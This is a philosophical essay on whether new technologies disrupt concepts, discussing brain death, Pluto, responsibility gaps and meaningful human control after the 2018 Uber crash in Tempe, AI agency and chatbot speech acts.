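| After the ventilator | Dead and not dead (conflict) | Dead and not dead (conflict) |
| After the redefinition of death | Alive | Dead, with no name of their own (gap) |
| After the new concept | Alive | Brain dead, and so dead |

Marchiori and Scharp find the same pattern in the Pluto case. Astronomers resolved the conflict over the number of planets by requiring a planet to have cleared its orbit of debris, and then filled the resulting gap with the concept of a dwarf planet.

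They say the staged account explains a disagreement between Hopster, who treated the ventilator as an overlap, and Löhr, who called it a gap because it led to a new concept. On this account, each was describing a different part of the same process. But Hopster didn't use the word "overlap" in the passage they cite. He wrote only that the ventilator had put the distinction between dead and alive "under pressure", which is compatible with either an overlap or a gap.

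The top row of the table obscures a serious problem. Doctors had been keeping polio patients in iron lungs since the late 1920s. Many of these patients couldn't breathe on their own but were fully conscious, and nobody thought they were dead. So the concept of death can't have included the rule that anyone who doesn't breathe unaided is dead. Yet Marchiori and Scharp's second stage implies a conflict for every ventilated patient with a beating heart, whatever the state of the brain.

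They admit to idealising the history, and they could choose a better principle, such as that someone is dead once they have permanently lost both consciousness and the ability to breathe. That principle would conflict with the heartbeat rule in the right patients, but not in the polio patients. But if philosophers can pick the principle afterwards to produce the conflict they expect, the account will be better at describing past disruptions than at identifying new ones.

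The order of events is doubtful too. Mollaret and Goulon had a concept for these patients in 1959, well before the redefinition that supposedly created the need for one. Marchiori and Scharp could answer that *coma dépassé* named a condition and not a way of being dead, but the Harvard committee later described irreversible coma and proposed it as a criterion for death in the same report. Likewise, the International Astronomical Union defined "planet" and "dwarf planet" in a single resolution. The stages make sense as steps in an argument, where one change creates the need for another, but there is little evidence that the gaps existed for any length of time.

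### Beetles and other interruptions

Marchiori and Scharp count a newly discovered species as a disruption, because a conceptual scheme that seemed complete turns out not to be. They also count new materials, such as a polymer that MIT engineers made in 2022. A referee pointed out that conceptual schemes are rarely complete. They replied that a scheme can seem complete until a disruption exposes the gap.

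But a biologist who finds an unknown beetle doesn't usually think her classification scheme was complete. Biologists describe thousands of new species a year and have an orderly procedure for naming them, so adding one is a clear example of biological classification working normally.

Marchiori and Scharp accept that disruptions happen regularly, and their "mild" category is meant for cases like the beetle. This keeps the theory consistent but makes "disruption" a much weaker term. ESDiT's case for rethinking ethical concepts depends on disruptions that leave people unable to judge what to do. Evidence that disruption in the wider sense is common does not show that disruptions of this kind are common.

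For example, Marchiori and Scharp say that AI technologies disrupted the conceptual scheme and that the new concept "artificial intelligence" appeased the disruption. But John McCarthy and his colleagues coined the term in a 1955 research proposal, when there was hardly any such technology to classify. Even if the new term did settle something, it didn't settle whether an AI system can be a moral agent, which they themselves list as a disruption.

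Marchiori and Scharp say that a concept's "normal functioning" is the pattern of using it for certain purposes in certain situations. They note that philosophers disagree about whether concepts have functions in any substantial sense, and don't take sides. Herman Cappelen is a prominent sceptic, while Sigurd Jorem thinks a concept's function is whatever people use it for. On Jorem's view, it is hard to distinguish an interruption of normal functioning from any other change in use.

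In a 2025 dissertation at Central European University, Kazankov proposes a richer account, on which a concept's function is the effects that motivate a group to keep the expression, often without realising it. On this view, people presumably keep the word "dead" partly because it helps them settle when to stop treatment, hold a funeral and read the will. Unlike the beetle, the ventilator interrupted effects of this kind. This account might give Marchiori and Scharp a narrower and more useful definition, but it would commit them to a disputed theory of functions.

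It might also help with conceptual misalignment, which Marchiori and Scharp leave for future work. If disruption means an interruption of normal functioning, a concept that people go on using smoothly doesn't sound disrupted. They suggest in a footnote that they may treat misalignments as conflicts between constitutive principles and values. They would then have to say that a concept can stop functioning normally without any of its users noticing.

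Leaving out misalignments is a loss for ethics, because they are the cases in which people have gone wrong without realising it. Hopster (2024), writing at almost the same time, kept all three of the book's types. He argued that overlaps and misalignments, as well as gaps, can contribute to an unfair distribution of the means people have to make sense of their experience, so that the experiences of marginalised people count for less.

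Marchiori and Scharp have received little direct reply since then. In *Do New Technologies Change Our Moral Norms?*, Hillenbrink and Löhr (2026) say that the ventilator and other technologies challenge existing concepts and create situations that conceptual frameworks "can no longer fully explain", a description that fits both conflicts and gaps.

### Concepts that were never settled

All of these definitions assume that a concept worked before it was disrupted. Hopster and colleagues themselves worry that talk of conceptual disruption may suggest a "reified and monistic" view of concepts, as if each had one clear meaning that everybody shared until a technology disrupted it. They call the concern legitimate and say that a plausible account should avoid this view.

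Some of their own examples show how hard that is. Philosophers have always argued about what it is to be human, so robots can't have upset an agreed answer. The boundary between what is inside and outside the body was arguably never clear either. An artificial womb makes the question pressing, because someone has to decide whether a third party who switches it off violates anyone's bodily integrity. Hopster and colleagues say that in such cases the disruption is a call to clarify what was vague before. This is sensible, but calling for a concept to be clarified is much weaker than overturning it, and philosophers can do so without new technology.

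Contested concepts are an even bigger problem for Marchiori and Scharp's account. They say that people who share a concept presuppose its constitutive principles and expect others to do the same. But two people arguing about whether an embryo is a person expect to disagree, and neither thinks the other is misusing the word. A contested concept may therefore have few constitutive principles for a new fact to contradict. This means the account works better for concepts like "planet" than for "person" or "autonomy", which matter more to ESDiT.

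The best defence is probably that people can agree on how to apply a concept even when they disagree about how to define it. Before the ventilator, a Catholic and a materialist disagreed about what death was, but they could nearly always agree on who had died. The ventilator ended that agreement. On this view, anyone who claims that a technology has disrupted a concept should be able to name a group of people who previously knew how to apply it. Hopster and colleagues suggest studying large collections of texts to detect changes in how people use words, which could provide some of the evidence.

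Hopster and colleagues treat disruption as relative to a community's conceptual framework, but they do not say how to tell where one framework ends and another begins. This makes it hard to say who belongs to a community, since neighbours can differ in their concepts as much as distant peoples do.

In December 2013, doctors in Oakland, California, declared a 13-year-old girl, Jahi McMath, brain dead. Her family believed she was alive as long as her heart was beating. They moved her to New Jersey, where the law lets people reject brain-based criteria on religious grounds, and she remained on a ventilator until 2018. American doctors had by then used the concept of brain death for more than forty years, but it had not resolved the conflict for her family.

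## Whether concepts really change, and what the framework adds to the ethics of AI

Jahi McMath's family and her doctors disagreed about whether she was dead, but they may have shared one concept of death and interpreted it differently. In the PhilPeople abstract of *Do socially disruptive technologies really change our concepts or just our conceptions?* (2023), Löhr asks whether disruption changes concepts such as person, nature and death, or only how people operationalise and apply them. He argues that philosophers of these technologies should not focus on changes to individual concepts.

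The programme's 2023 chapter allows for disruptions of both concepts and conceptions. Birth is one of its better candidates for a change in a concept itself. If a foetus develops in an artificial womb for forty weeks, "giving birth" seems the wrong name for taking it out, because giving birth involves two living beings and this involves only one. Hopster and colleagues suggest that people might need a separate concept for the event, but adding one would leave the old concept of birth unchanged.

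Van de Poel (2025), in *The distinction between generic and specific concepts*, generalises this third possibility, in which people add a narrower concept and leave the broad one unchanged. He calls a concept "generic" if people use it in many contexts or for many purposes, as they do with control, freedom, nature and responsibility. A "specific" concept has a well-defined function in a particular practice, though the distinction is a matter of degree. Engineers, for example, speak of closed-loop control when a system's output feeds back into it, as in a thermostat, and political theorists speak of democratic control. Nobody has to choose between these two concepts, so they are not rival conceptions of control in the way that two theories of justice are rivals.

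Van de Poel uses it to dispute Marchiori and Scharp's claim that experts redefined death before they introduced brain death. He thinks the Harvard committee introduced a specific concept for deciding how to treat certain comatose patients and when surgeons could take their organs, and never meant to redefine death in general. In his view, the committee succeeded because it kept those decisions apart from larger questions about life and death.

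This is a better description of the committee's aims than of what followed. A doctor who declares a patient brain dead tells the family that she has died, and the law generally treats her as dead for every other purpose too. California had issued a death certificate for McMath, so her family could hardly regard brain death as just a technical term used in hospitals.

Van de Poel mainly argues that philosophers can design specific concepts but not generic ones. A generic concept has no single function against which to judge a redesign. It is also so entangled with other concepts that changing it in isolation is impossible or harmful. Nobody controls how a whole population uses a word like "freedom", and it is unclear who would have the right to. Generic concepts do change, but he thinks deliberate attempts to change them are social and political interventions that it is misleading to call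 "engineering". He compares designing a specific concept to designing a car, and changing a generic one to changing a transport system.

If he is right, ESDiT's remedy works least well for the concepts about which the programme makes its boldest claims, such as responsibility and nature. These are generic concepts, whereas the specific ones that philosophers can redesign are often already defined by professionals. Van de Poel, who belongs to the programme, accepts much of this. He thinks generic concepts are flexible enough to resist most disruption, but that when one is disrupted, the damage is greater and harder to repair. He even asks whether societies might sometimes have reason to restrain a technology to protect a concept.

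### Responsibility for autonomous systems

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". People are normally responsible for what a machine does only if they can control it and foresee its behaviour to some extent. A machine that learns while in use may follow rules that neither its makers nor its operator chose or could have predicted. If it then harms someone, Matthias argued, it may be unfair to hold anyone responsible.

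A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 shows how hard it can be to tell such a gap from other problems. An Uber test car driving itself at night killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road. The safety driver had been looking at her phone. Federal investigators found that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Its designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, and the driver eventually pleaded guilty to endangerment.

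One could say that the concept of responsibility was misaligned here. Prosecutors applied it without difficulty, but the blame fell on someone who had no say in the design. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a system as the front of a car absorbs the force of a collision. On this diagnosis, designers shouldn't rely on a human to do something that people do badly, such as watching an empty road for hours, and regulators should place more of the duty on the company. But showing that the blame was unfairly distributed requires a moral argument. Once someone has made that argument, calling the concept misaligned adds little, since nothing in the meaning of "responsible" prevented prosecutors from charging Uber.

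In *Technology as Driver for Morally Motivated Conceptual Engineering*, Veluwenkamp, Capasso and colleagues (2022) instead blame the conception of control. They point out that philosophers usually take responsibility to require both control and awareness of the consequences. Engineers have traditionally said that someone controls a system if they can physically intervene in it. The driver in Tempe had control in this "operational" sense, because she could have braked. Veluwenkamp and colleagues think this conception leads to verdicts about autonomous systems that conflict with people's moral judgements, and that a better conception would remove the conflict.

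Their preferred replacement is "meaningful human control", a phrase that campaigners against autonomous weapons introduced in 2013 and that Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven later developed into a philosophical account. The account has two conditions. The system must *track* the relevant human reasons, meaning that it must respond to the considerations that ought to guide it. It must also be possible to *trace* its behaviour to at least one person who understands what the system can do and recognises that they are answerable for it.

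The Uber car failed the first condition, because a person in the road is a reason to stop wherever they are crossing. It probably failed the second as well, unless somebody at the company understood this limitation and accepted responsibility for it. A designer who adopted the standard would have had to fix the software before testing the car in traffic. A regulator could refuse a permit to any company that can't trace the car's behaviour to a named person.

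Van de Poel also uses meaningful human control as an example, and it shows how hard these categories are to tell apart. He first lists it as a specific concept and later presents it as a new conception of control. The first description fits better, because an engineer needs to know both whether anyone can stop the car (operational control) and whether the car responds to the right reasons (meaningful human control). But if meaningful human control is an addition to operational control, self-driving cars gave people a reason to adopt a new concept without changing the concept of control.

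He also holds that a specific concept's designers can work out what to aim for from its function. But the concept in this case has two functions, to reduce the risk to other people and to allow fair judgements of responsibility, and these can conflict. A car whose passengers can't interfere might kill fewer people but make it less clear who is responsible for the remaining deaths. The concept's function can't determine which of these matters more.

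A sceptic will say that no new concept was needed, because the dispute was about negligence, which the law already covers. The investigators in Tempe named the driver's inattention as the probable cause, but they also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its drivers and a failure to deal with the complacency that automation encourages. They recommended that Arizona require companies to explain, before testing such cars, how they would handle inattentive operators. The concept of meaningful human control leads to much the same advice, which the investigators gave in ordinary language. Legislators can also make manufacturers pay for harm without proof of fault, as the European Union's 2024 directive on product liability does for defective software, including AI.

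For cars, the sceptic seems mostly right. The best reply is that compensation isn't the same as blame, and Matthias was asking who is morally responsible. His question is more troubling for autonomous weapons, which Hillenbrink and Löhr give as an example of technology that challenges the concept of responsibility. War crimes generally require intent or something close to it. If a weapon kills civilians in a way that nobody intended or could have foreseen, paying their families doesn't settle whether anyone committed a crime. But people may understand what responsibility means and conclude that nobody bears it. That would give them a reason not to build the weapon, but not necessarily to revise the concept.

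### What Moor and Swierstra had already said

The idea that technology unsettles the concepts people need to judge it is older than ESDiT. In *What Is Computer Ethics?* (1985), the American philosopher James Moor wrote that computers create "policy vacuums" by letting people do things for which there are no rules, and that anyone who tries to write the rules often discovers a "conceptual muddle". His example was how to protect a computer program, which might be an idea, which nobody can own, the expression of an idea, which copyright covers, or a process that someone could patent. ESDiT would call this an overlap. Moor also thought that computers would make people ask more basic questions. Television networks had begun to use them to project the winner of American elections while people in the western states were still voting. For Moor, this raised the question of what a fair election is,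 not just how efficiently a computer counts votes.

Swierstra's work on technomoral change supplied another part of the idea, that a technology can change the moral standards people use to judge it. ESDiT's members openly build on this work. At *Conceptual Engineering and Socially Disruptive Technologies*, a 2022 workshop organised by Löhr and Hopster, Lily Frank, Julia Hermann and Naomi Jacobs used a "techno-moral scenario", a method from Swierstra and his colleagues. They imagined a future in which babies develop entirely in artificial wombs and asked how the rights, duties and expectations of mothers would change.

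ESDiT adds to these precedents by distinguishing a missing concept from competing ones, whereas Moor had no typology of muddles. The distinction at least suggests different remedies, although it gives unclear results in hard cases such as social robots. There is also room for a more precise account of the role of concepts in technomoral change. *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change*, a reply to John Danaher and Henrik Skaug Sætra's list of mechanisms, adds that concepts mediate a technology's moral effects. One of its examples is reproductive autonomy, whose moral implications became clear only in combination with new medical technology.

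The programme also connects the study of disruption with conceptual engineering. The general aim isn't new, since Moor had already asked philosophers to supply a coherent conceptual framework for policy, but they now have a literature on methods that wasn't available to him. *Socially Disruptive Technologies and Conceptual Engineering* (Veluwenkamp, Hopster and colleagues, 2024) introduced a journal issue of seven articles on this connection, with topics including trust in blockchain applications. Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven want to make conceptual engineering part of how designers turn values into technical requirements. For instance, an engineer asked for a product that respects privacy has to decide what counts as respecting it.

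### Preserving a concept's function

Hopster and Löhr made the most distinctive addition at the 2022 workshop and in an article the following year. Philosophers usually describe conceptual engineering as an attempt to improve concepts, but Hopster and Löhr argue that when a technology prompts it, the aim is often only to keep a conceptual scheme working, which they call "adaptation". The concept of brain death was an improvement on the confusion that the ventilator had caused, but it wasn't obviously an improvement on the situation before the ventilator, when nobody needed it.

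Adaptation can also mean defending an existing concept rather than redesigning it. For example, a company that makes companion robots would profit if people came to believe that loving behaviour is all there is to love. Ethicists might respond by insisting that love requires certain feelings and intentions.

Hopster and Löhr admit that restoring a concept's function is itself a sort of improvement, so their distinction concerns people's reasons for acting more than the results. The distinction is still useful because someone who wants to change the concept of marriage on the grounds that it is unjust has to show that it was bad all along, whereas a doctor who can't classify a patient only has to show that the old concept no longer works.

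But restoring a concept's function is only worthwhile if the function was worth having. In the 1950s and 1960s, American courts had to decide whether children conceived with donor sperm were legitimate. A successful adaptation would have given the courts a clear new test of legitimacy, but it was better to stop treating some children worse than others because of how they were conceived. Hopster and Löhr don't deny that such cases exist, but the language of adaptation makes it easy to overlook them.

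### Objections to revising concepts

People may have no obligation to accept even a well-designed concept. Van de Poel thinks this problem of authority is manageable for specific concepts, since doctors have some standing to define medical terms and astronomers to define "planet", but severe for generic ones. Philosophers who redesign the concept of liberty so that it no longer conflicts with justice may be hiding a political disagreement that citizens ought to have. He doesn't want governments to redesign such basic concepts either, because he thinks that would be authoritarian. Löhr had argued in 2022 that even good reasons for changing a concept don't by themselves justify lobbying for the change if it would be disruptive.

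Sarkar also raises the question of authority, pointing out that most of the 2023 book's contributors work at Dutch universities and that African and Māori ideas appear in it more as illustrations than as foundations. He adds that policymakers would struggle to turn the book's analysis into rules.

One response is to involve more people. *Rethinking philosophical methodology* (2025), which Löhr co-wrote, recommends borrowing from Value Sensitive Design, a method engineers use to take account of the values of everyone a product affects. This would help, though it is not clear how much. Carmakers, insurers and pedestrians would all have views about what counts as control of a car, and someone would still have to decide whose view to adopt.

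Strawson's complaint that revising a concept changes the subject also applies to responsibility. Veluwenkamp and colleagues reply that a new conception is still on topic if it is similar enough to the old one, for example because it plays the same role. Redefining "justice" to mean the blue sky would fail this test. Van de Poel is less worried, because on a functional view of concepts it may not matter whether the subject has changed so long as the new concept does what people need. This is acceptable for an engineering standard, but if a legislature declared that the owner of a car is always "responsible" for it, Herzberg's relatives would still want to know whether anyone had done wrong. Meaningful human control avoids this criticism because it doesn't guarantee that somebody will qualify. Engineers can use it to identify systems over which nobody has the right sort of control, and then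 change them.

Lundgren asked at the 2022 workshop, and again in a 2024 article, whether philosophers could design concepts that new technology can't disrupt. His example is a definition of information security that he developed with Niklas Möller. Roughly, information is secure if the right people have appropriate access to it, relative to the needs of a given stakeholder. Under this definition, a system can be secure for an intelligence agency and insecure for the citizens the agency watches. New technology is unlikely to refute the definition, because any new threat will only affect what access is appropriate.

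Lundgren acknowledges that this partly moves the difficulty from the concept to its application. Responsibility could be treated the same way, by defining people as responsible for whatever was under their appropriate control. No machine would ever disrupt that definition, but it wouldn't help anyone decide a case. A concept specific enough to guide a designer can also turn out to be wrong.

There is also very little evidence about whether any of this works. Sarkar complains that the 2023 book lacks a method for studying conceptual disruption empirically and that its chapter on robots makes little use of research on how people interact with them. Van de Poel suggests that conceptual engineers try out a new concept and adjust it based on the results. This would be fairly easy for meaningful human control. Researchers could give two groups of engineers the same design for a delivery robot,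 one with the philosophical definition and the other with an ordinary safety checklist, and see which group finds more of its faults.

### Agents and chatbots

Evidence is most clearly needed where philosophers who accept the framework make opposite recommendations. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, published an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, which it described as digital minds that nobody could reliably control. A group of AI ethicists replied that such language attributes agency to software and draws attention away from the companies that build it. Hopster and Löhr interpret the reply as a charge of conceptual misalignment, in that calling a language model an agent makes it easier for developers to avoid responsibility, even though it may feel natural.

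A year earlier, at the ESDiT workshop, Klaudia Klonowska and Sadjad Soltanzadeh had proposed extending the concept of agency to machines. They define agents as entities that affect their context, and they hold that agency comes in degrees. On their account, a military commander who only presses a button has less agency than the AI system that assesses the threat. They worry that rules requiring a "human in the loop" depend on the human using their full abilities, although people who work with automated systems tend to lose skills and trust the machine too much.

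Both sides want people to keep control of AI, and both can say that the current concept of agency serves this aim badly. Calling this a misalignment doesn't settle which way to revise the concept. The answer might depend on more ordinary questions, such as whether people blame developers less when they think of a program as an agent. Klonowska and Soltanzadeh's definition of agency also seems too broad, since a hurricane would count as an agent because of its impact.

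Newer work on AI uses conceptual engineering, but work that depends on the notion of disruption is harder to find. Uppsala University's *Rethinking key concepts in the age of AI* (2026) describes a paper by Roger McDermott, Mats Daniels, John N. Brown and Åsa Cajander on the concept of explanation. Modern AI models are so complex that their decisions are difficult to explain, which matters in education and public administration, where people expect transparency. A student who appeals against an automated grade wants to know what was wrong with her essay, and a list of the factors that influenced the model may not tell her. One can usefully ask what kind of explanation she is owed without first deciding whether AI has disrupted the concept.

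Löhr returns to the responsibility gap in *Why Proxy Accounts of AI Speech Acts Fail* (2026). He criticises the popular view that a chatbot can make assertions and promises only as a stand-in for a person or company. He argues that this view works for only a few of the things chatbots say, and suggests that no human can be held responsible for most of the rest.

A Canadian case from 2024 is probably one of the few. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. When he sued, the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered Air Canada to pay, on the ordinary ground that a company must take reasonable care to keep the information on its website accurate. When a companion chatbot tells a lonely user that it will always be there for him, it is much less clear who, if anyone,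 has made a promise. The company may owe him honesty about what the product is, but it has hardly promised to be his friend for life.
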